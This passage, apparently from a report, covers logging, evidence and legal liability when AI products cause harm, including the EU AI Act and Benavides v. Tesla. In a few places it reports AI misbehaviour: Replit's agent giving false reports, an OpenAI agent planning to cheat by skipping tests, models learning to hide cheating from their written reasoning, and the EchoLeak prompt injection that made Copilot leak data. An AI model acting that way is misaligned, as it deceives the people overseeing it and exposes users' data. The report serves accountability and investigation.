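The vendor's harness can create a random identifier for each request and send it with every call. If each company stores that identifier with its own log entry, the parts of the trace that different companies hold can be linked. The vendor should also keep any request number the supplier returns, in case the supplier drops the shared identifier.

Without such links, it can remain unclear whether a model was even involved. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek reported in November that press accounts citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The US military was using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time.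 Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The public record therefore supports no finding for or against the model. Only someone with access to the operator's records could establish whether Claude processed information about the school, what it received, and what the people who approved the strike saw.

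### Showing that nobody changed the log

The companies that hold the records may also be defending themselves, so investigators need a way to detect later edits. A common method is a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. Each log entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

*h*(*t*) = H(*h*(*t* − 1), entry *t*).

If someone edits entry 40 in the log, its fingerprint and all the later ones stop matching. A company that controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so it should deposit the latest one with an outside body at regular intervals, perhaps every hour. The company then can't rewrite earlier entries without contradicting the deposit.

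This does not detect an entry that was false from the start or an event that nobody logged. Records from two companies can help with both. If the vendor fingerprints the exact text it sent and the supplier fingerprints what it received, a mismatch shows that one record is wrong or that the text changed on the way. The agent should not be able to write to the log. Replit's agent gave its customer false reports, and an agent that could edit its own history might also damage the evidence.

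### Retention, privacy and trade secrets

Ezell and colleagues separate what a developer should put in an incident report from what it should keep for investigators who ask.

| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
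| System | Exact version, temperature, seed, links to public documentation | Training and test documentation, and a log of changes to the training, harness and other components |
| Tools | Name, version, permitted actions, access requirements | Calls, results and errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after use |

The list suits a product in which one developer runs most of the system. It has no separate entry for human approvals. It also lacks one for an identifier shared by several companies, which the clinic's investigators would need to link the companies' records.

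Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete logs for a default period, and for longer when an incident needs investigation or an agent does riskier work, such as handling money. As an example of practice in 2025, they cite Anthropic, which kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after it detected a violation of its usage policies. Thirty days is short for a medical injury that a patient may not notice or report for months.

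Both OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored no data by default. A clinic has good reason to want one because its requests contain health records. But the supplier then can't confirm what M received, so the vendor or the clinic must keep the full text. The supplier could still keep a fingerprint of each request, which should include a secret random value. Otherwise, an outsider could work out a short text, such as a dose, by testing guesses until one matched.

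Companies can delete patients' records sooner than software versions, configuration changes and filter rules, which they can keep for years because these usually contain no personal data. Once somebody reports an injury, each company should suspend deletion for the affected run and for a sample of similar ones.

Redacting the trace protects patients but can change the result of a replay. Removing the kidney result would change M's task, and *Position is Power* found that even a demographic detail about the user can change what a model writes. The clinic should therefore keep an encrypted original for replays and a redacted copy for people who only need to read the trace.

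Suppliers also worry that investigators will expose their code or their model. Ezell and colleagues suggest secure access programmes, in which investigators work on the company's premises or through a restricted connection. In the clinic case, the supplier could also run the replays itself while an independent expert chooses the inputs and watches the results. The expert would learn how often M omits the kidney rule without seeing the model's weights. If the supplier refuses, a court may be able to order disclosure, but only of what still exists.

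### Recorded reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators should keep it. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's written reasoning included a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. An investigator who saw only the finished code could have mistaken the missing tests for an oversight.

A log of the model's reasoning might also have helped explain EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public advisories don't include the model's reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests or recognized the difference and complied anyway. These two failures might need different fixes.

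But written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer. Developers can make this worse by penalising a model for writing about cheating, because the model may learn to cheat without writing about it. A mention of the patient's poor kidney function in M's reasoning is good evidence that the information reached M, but M may also have used the information without mentioning it. If M writes "the sheet already adjusts for kidney function", investigators can test this explanation by replaying the run with a sheet explicitly labelled as not adjusting for it.

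What a model wrote before an action is better evidence of why it acted than an explanation it gave afterwards, such as the Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked". By then, someone may have accused the model of a mistake, and the accusation may influence its explanation. The log should therefore record when the model wrote each passage and whether the passage is the full reasoning or a summary. Some suppliers give customers only a summary, which may leave out the sentence that explains the action.

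### Technical standards

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity, has conventions for generative AI. They define common names for the model a developer requested, the model that answered, the temperature and seed, tool calls, and the conversation identifier. Companies that use the same names can combine their records more easily. A related web standard, Trace Context, defines how one company's service passes an identifier to the next company's.

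As of 2025, the conventions made recording the content of prompts and replies optional and recommended leaving it off by default, because the content can be sensitive and very large. A vendor could therefore follow the conventions and still have no copy of the dosing sheet or the draft. That default is reasonable for monitoring speed and cost but unsuitable for a medical product. The vendor can turn on content recording, or store the content somewhere more secure and put a reference to it in the log.

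The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on a more general standard for logging in AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. The 2025 draft covers common capabilities and requirements for recording events, and a shared way of describing them. European standards bodies planned to use the standard to support the logging rules in the EU AI Act, and it could settle many of the details that the Act leaves open.

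### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act includes duties to keep logs and report serious incidents, but the logging duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The logging duties will cover "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as identifying people by their faces, and Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices. The clinic's assistant would probably count as a medical device and fall under Annex I.

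| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | The same dates |
| 26 | The deployer, meaning the organisation using the system, monitors it and keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | The same dates |
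| 73 | The provider reports serious incidents and investigates them | 2 August 2026, with doubts about whom it covers before the dates above |

Under the amended Act, a system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives little detail about what to record. Logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after sale, and the deployer's own monitoring. The article sets minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Those systems must record when each use started and ended, the database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

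For any other product, Article 12 does not name the model version, the prompts, the retrieved text, the sampling settings, the tool results or the filter's decisions. A regulator could argue that all of these are relevant to identifying risks, but a vendor could just as easily log only times and error messages and argue that it had complied. The article mentions human approvals only in the biometric rule and does not mention an identifier shared between companies.

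Another gap in the retention rules is that providers must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control" (RGPD's *Article 19*). The European Commission's *Article 26* limits deployers' duty in the same way. In the clinic, the model supplier is normally neither the provider nor the deployer of the dosing assistant, so these articles don't require it to keep its records of individual requests. The vendor can't keep those records either, because it never received them. Deployers may also struggle to prove that they comply. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most medium-sized companies have retention policies but often can't show that these cover their AI systems.

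The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report a serious incident within 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody died, and two days for widespread infringements of EU law or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete, but a provider that waited 15 days could lose evidence it needs. In the Replit case, for example, the database history typically lasted no more than seven days.

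To protect evidence, the article also requires a provider to tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This would cover a vendor that rewrote the clinic's system prompt to see whether the overdoses stopped. The duty binds the provider of the high-risk system, so it would probably not stop the model supplier from replacing M in a routine update.

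It is unclear whom Article 73 covers today. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. But the EU postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so a provider could argue that it has nothing to report before December 2027 or August 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, however, treats the duty as already binding on providers of many Annex I products. The Commission's guidance was due by August 2025, and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* announced a draft that was open for consultation until 7 November that year.

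The clinic's overdose might not need a report under Article 73. For AI systems that are medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law. Physical injuries fall under the reporting rules for medical devices, which were not written to capture prompts or retrieved text.

The vendor must therefore get most of the missing fields through its contracts. Article 25 of the Act will help, because it requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendments allow fines for breaking that rule. For the clinic's assistant, the agreement with the model supplier should specify the exact version record, the shared identifier, the retention period, and how long the supplier will keep old versions of M available for replay.

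## Using causal findings to assign legal responsibility

An agreement between the vendor and the model supplier binds only those two companies. A patient injured by an overdose would usually sue in tort, the branch of law that covers harm whether or not the parties have a contract. The court would then have to use the causal findings to decide how much each company must pay.

### From cause to payment

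Courts start with *factual cause* and usually apply the but-for test. In most US civil cases, the claimant has to show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the defendant's failure. When two failures were each enough to cause the harm, as with R and M in the clinic's first incident, many courts treat both as causes, much as the NESS test does.

The claimant must also show *legal cause*, or proximate cause, which stops liability from extending to every consequence of a mistake. Suppose the overdose keeps the patient in hospital overnight and part of the ceiling falls on her. The outdated dosing sheet is a but-for cause of her head injury. But a court would probably not hold the vendor liable for that injury, because a falling ceiling is not one of the risks that make an outdated sheet dangerous.

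If several parties are legally responsible, the jury or judge assigns each a percentage of the responsibility under *comparative fault*. The percentages reflect both how badly each party behaved and how much it contributed to the harm.

How much a party pays for a given percentage also depends on whether liability is several or joint and several. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the full award from any one defendant, who must then try to recover the others' shares. Suppose the clinic's patient wins $1 million, and the jury assigns 50 per cent to the filter company, 30 per cent to the vendor and 20 per cent to the model supplier. The filter company is insolvent and uninsured.

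| Rule | Supplier pays | Vendor pays | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $200,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Joint and several; the solvent companies split the missing half in proportion to their shares | $400,000 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Joint and several; the patient collects from the supplier, which recovers only the vendor's own share | $700,000 | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |

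The supplier's share is 20 per cent in every row. If the vendor were also insolvent, joint and several liability could leave the supplier paying the whole million. The choice of rule matters far more than whether the share should be 15 or 25 per cent, which experts could spend months arguing over.

### Benavides v. Tesla: the evidence on causation

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami had to divide responsibility between a driver and his car's software. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a rural road in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 mph, then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the Tahoe.

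McGee's part was easy to establish, since both sides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The case against Tesla rested on three missing features. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which argues for Tesla, lists them as a restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check their attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. Each feature raises a separate question about what would have happened if Tesla had included it.

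The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) recounts that the car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but neither warned McGee about them nor braked. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) replied that the detection came from a "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and could not brake or steer. If so, the car's records show that one component detected these objects, but not that the braking system received the information.

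The claimants pointed to McGee's record of inattention. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts", each of which disabled Autopilot until he put the car in park and back into drive. One of the claimants' experts said that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Tesla called this speculative, but the court let the jury hear it. It was harder to prove whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot, and the claimants' expert Mary Cummings conceded that she could not know. Nobody can rerun a journey with the driver in the same initial state, so evidence about what he would have done has to come from his past behaviour and from other drivers.

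The jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee, the driver, and 33 per cent to Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that McGee had already settled with the claimants and was not a defendant. Florida law still lets a jury assign a share to someone outside the case. Rane writes in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that the jury found Tesla's attempt to blame the driver unconvincing, but this overstates the result, since the jury assigned him most of the responsibility.

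If the crash required both McGee's inattention and a defect in the car, the Shapley value would assign half of the causal contribution to each. The jury's figures therefore can't be read as a measure of causal contribution, and probably include a judgement that McGee behaved worse.

### The missing crash data

The claimants nearly went to trial without the best evidence of what the software had done. After a crash, a Tesla compiles a "snapshot" of data that the company can use to make a video of what the car's systems detected and commanded. The claimants began asking for the crash data in May 2023, but Tesla said it had never received the complete snapshot.

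In August 2024 the claimants obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) states that Tesla had the snapshot on its servers all along. Tesla said that a search of its indexes had failed to find the file, and called this a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence.

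The claimants asked the judge to rule in their favour outright, or at least to treat the car as defective. US courts usually reserve such sanctions for wilful or bad-faith violations that harm the other side and that a lesser penalty would not remedy. The judge granted the motion only in part. By Tesla's account, she found neither bad faith nor prejudice, since the claimants had the data well before trial.

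The dispute may still have affected the verdict. The claimants' lawyers told the jury that Tesla's handling of the data showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla quotes Cummings as telling the press that the jury thought the punitive damages were for a cover-up. That is one witness's impression, and the judge had ruled that the data issue was irrelevant to punitive damages. But it suggests that a company's handling of a record can hurt it more than the record's contents.

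### How 33 per cent became $243 million

The jury valued the parents' loss at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and Angulo's at $70 million, according to Tesla's motion. Tesla owed only its share of each amount.

| | Full damages | Tesla's 33 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.6 million |

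The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought the judgment to about $243 million. The claimants could not collect the other $86 million in compensation from Tesla because it was McGee's share, though they could have under joint and several liability.

Each percentage point of responsibility was worth $1.29 million in compensation. Tesla argues that Florida limits punitive damages to three times the compensation it owes after the reduction for McGee's fault. If Tesla wins that argument, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million, and each point would add or remove another $3.87 million, for a total of $5.16 million.

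In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and said that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or reduce the punitive award to three times the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, so Tesla's 33 per cent share is not final. Tesla argues that McGee was the sole cause or that, if not, his share should be much closer to 100 per cent.

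### When a component supplier is liable for the product

Tesla made both the car and its software, whereas a model supplier usually makes only one part of someone else's product. US courts commonly hold a component supplier liable if a defect in the component causes the harm. They also do so if the supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the product and that integration makes the product defective. Selling a sound component to a company that uses it badly is not enough to make the supplier liable.

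In the clinic example, if M did not follow an explicit instruction to halve the dose, its draft would be evidence of a defect in M. If the vendor's prompt never mentioned the kidney rule, the supplier could reply that M followed its instructions, though that reply would be weaker if the supplier's engineers had helped write the prompt. The same distinction matters for interactions, such as when a new model and a new prompt are dangerous only together. It is hard to call such a failure a defect in the model alone, but a supplier that helped combine the two may still be liable.

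A federal judge in Florida considered this rule in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case involving a language model. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, following months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She also sued Google, where the app's founders had previously worked on language models. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to continue, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as a component manufacturer, because the complaint alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.

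At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that Google's technology contributed to the death. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided what either company had caused or how to divide responsibility. The 2025 order is the only guidance model suppliers can take from the case.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan would rely mainly on negligence rather than product liability. Under negligence, a developer is liable if its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. Ramakrishnan argues that this approach takes better account of the benefits that a general-purpose model brings to people other than its buyers. Besides proving causation, the clinic's patient would then have to show that the supplier had been careless about the kidney rule,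 for example by not testing M on patients like her.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU is replacing its 1985 product liability rules with Directive 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including software provided over the internet. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but they don't have to prove negligence. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and loss of property or of data not used professionally, so the loss of Lemkin's business contacts would not qualify.

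The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the component was integrated under the product maker's control and made the product defective. The clinic's patient could therefore sue both the vendor and the model supplier. The supplier has a defence if it proves that the defect came from the product's design or the vendor's instructions. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the resulting defects.

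Under the directive, when several companies are liable, the patient can recover full compensation from any one of them. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what a company owes, although the injured person's own fault can. If the directive had applied to the *Benavides* jury's findings and the same sums, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million in compensation. McGee's fault would have mattered only if Tesla tried to recover money from him. Causal shares therefore matter mainly when the liable companies divide the compensation among themselves.

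The directive also makes causation easier to prove. Once claimants present enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with limits to protect trade secrets. Courts must presume a defect in three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose that evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of damage. The directive's preamble includes products that lack a logging function required by law, so the AI Act's record duties could matter here once they apply.
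- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

If a product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage.

A court must also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and if, even after disclosure, proving it would be excessively difficult for technical or scientific reasons. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The directive sets no numerical threshold for "likely". This lower standard of proof could be a substantial change in Germany, where a judge must normally be fully convinced.

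Defendants can rebut all these presumptions, and replay is one way to do so. The model supplier could use it to try to show that M drafts safe doses whenever it receives a current sheet, but only if the supplier kept the version of M that the patient's clinic used.

### Replay results in court

US federal courts admit expert evidence only if the side presenting it shows that it is more likely than not based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that were applied reliably. The crash tests in *Benavides* are a guide to how a judge might treat a replay. Tesla's expert drove 2019 models from Mercedes, Subaru and Volvo towards a stationary vehicle, to support the claim that no car on sale could have avoided the crash.

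The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida required the tests to be "so nearly the same in substantial particulars as to afford a fair comparison". It excluded a series run in daylight at 25 mph, in which the car approached the back of a target in the same lane. It admitted two series run at night at about 60 mph, in which the car approached the side of a vehicle, even though the drivers in one series swerved away before impact. The court left the jury to decide how much it mattered that the test cars' driver-assistance features were off throughout, because the two sides disagreed about which features had been active in McGee's car.

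By analogy, a judge would probably admit a replay of the clinic's incident that used the same version of M, the same sheet and the same patient record. A replay with a later version of M, or with a patient whose kidneys were healthy, would resemble the excluded tests. Placebo replays and a replay certificate would help show that the comparison was fair. If nobody had logged the temperature setting, the expert could run the replay at several plausible settings and report whether the answer changed.

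Even if a replay is admissible, the plaintiff must still persuade the court that the failure was more likely than not a cause of the harm. In the first incident, every placebo replay ended in harm, compared with one in five after the sheet was corrected. If the replays are faithful, the probability that a correct sheet would have prevented the harm is about 80 per cent, which meets the standard. In the second incident, that probability is at least 56 per cent, but with sampling error this minimum could be as low as 39 per cent. The law doesn't require the whole interval to exceed 50 per cent, but an opposing expert would point out that part of it falls below. Florida courts must find for the defendant when the probabilities are "at best evenly balanced", according to a case that Tesla cites.

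This threshold can leave harm caused by a fault uncompensated. Suppose a fault raises the risk of an overdose from 10 to 18 per cent, and repairing it never makes a safe dose unsafe. The fault then causes 8 of every 18 overdoses, or 44 per cent. If replay is the only evidence, none of the 18 patients can show that the fault probably caused their own overdose, so all 18 claims fail. A trace might distinguish the cases, for example by showing which drafts copied the wrong figure.

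### Shapley shares in court

The "more likely than not" test applies to the probability that a component was a cause of the harm, not to its Shapley share. M was certainly a cause of the clinic's first overdose, so it meets the test even though its share is only 17 per cent.

The share would be harder to admit under the rules on expert evidence, because other reasonable choices produced figures for M from 0 to 50 per cent. A judge could conclude that some of those choices should be made by the jury or settled by law. The supplier's lawyers could also point out that the formula leaves out who behaved badly, which must be considered under comparative fault.

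An expert could more easily defend presenting the results behind the calculation, which show which combinations of failures produced an unsafe dose and which did not. The jury could use those results to set its own percentages. A Shapley calculation may be more useful in arbitration between companies, because they can agree on the formula, the components and the reference behaviours in advance in their contract.

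### Should whoever controls the logs bear the burden of proof?

The first reason to shift the burden of proof is that claimants often lack access to the records. A patient can't replay a run that only the vendor and the supplier recorded. If she must prove causation without those records, a company benefits from keeping fewer of them. The *Benavides* claimants recovered the snapshot because the car's computer had survived in police custody. Someone harmed by a hosted model has no such second copy, and a readable log costs very little to store.

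Court sanctions only partly solve this problem. A US federal court can tell the jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable, but only if a party intended to deprive the other side of them. Routine deletion before anybody complains will rarely meet that test. Even when the records exist, disclosure can be slow. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that a judge in another Florida case against Tesla found that the company had wilfully disregarded discovery orders from 2023. Tesla produced 123,000 pages of reports, photographs, videos and test documents in July 2025, four days before the hearing on sanctions.

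However, a missing log is not a defect, and a company may have deleted it to protect patients' privacy. Even perfect records may not show whether a model that answers partly at random would have made the same mistake anyway, so a defendant that kept everything could lose simply because it bore the burden of proof. The clinic's vendor, which holds most of the trace, could also be held liable for an error by M that it had no way to prevent. Suppliers would have a reason to store nothing and leave both the records and the burden to their customers.

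Ramakrishnan raises the broader concern that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. An internal test that finds a dangerous failure can become evidence against the company that ran it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that broad liability would make manufacturers liable for every injury involving their products and deter them from adding safety features. The Chamber's members would benefit from narrower liability, but its concern is reasonable if a company can be held liable without good evidence that its product contributed to the injury.

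Rebuttable presumptions offer a compromise. Florida already has one for product defects, and it survived an August 2026 appeal over an exploding Ford Mustang (Rabb, 2026, *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*). Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for negligence, under which a claimant could reach a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model clearly falls short of legitimate safety expectations. Rane would let developers rebut presumptions with published analyses of their models' behaviour and independent tests, which would give them a reason to test. Such tests can show that a model is usually safe, but they can't establish what it did in a particular run.

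A narrower rule would meet many of the objections. The burden of proof could shift only on the fact that a missing record would have settled, and only against a company that controlled the record and had a duty to keep it. For example, if the model supplier could not show which version of M had answered, the court could presume it was the one known to omit the kidney rule. The patient would still have to prove that she received an unsafe dose and that it injured her.
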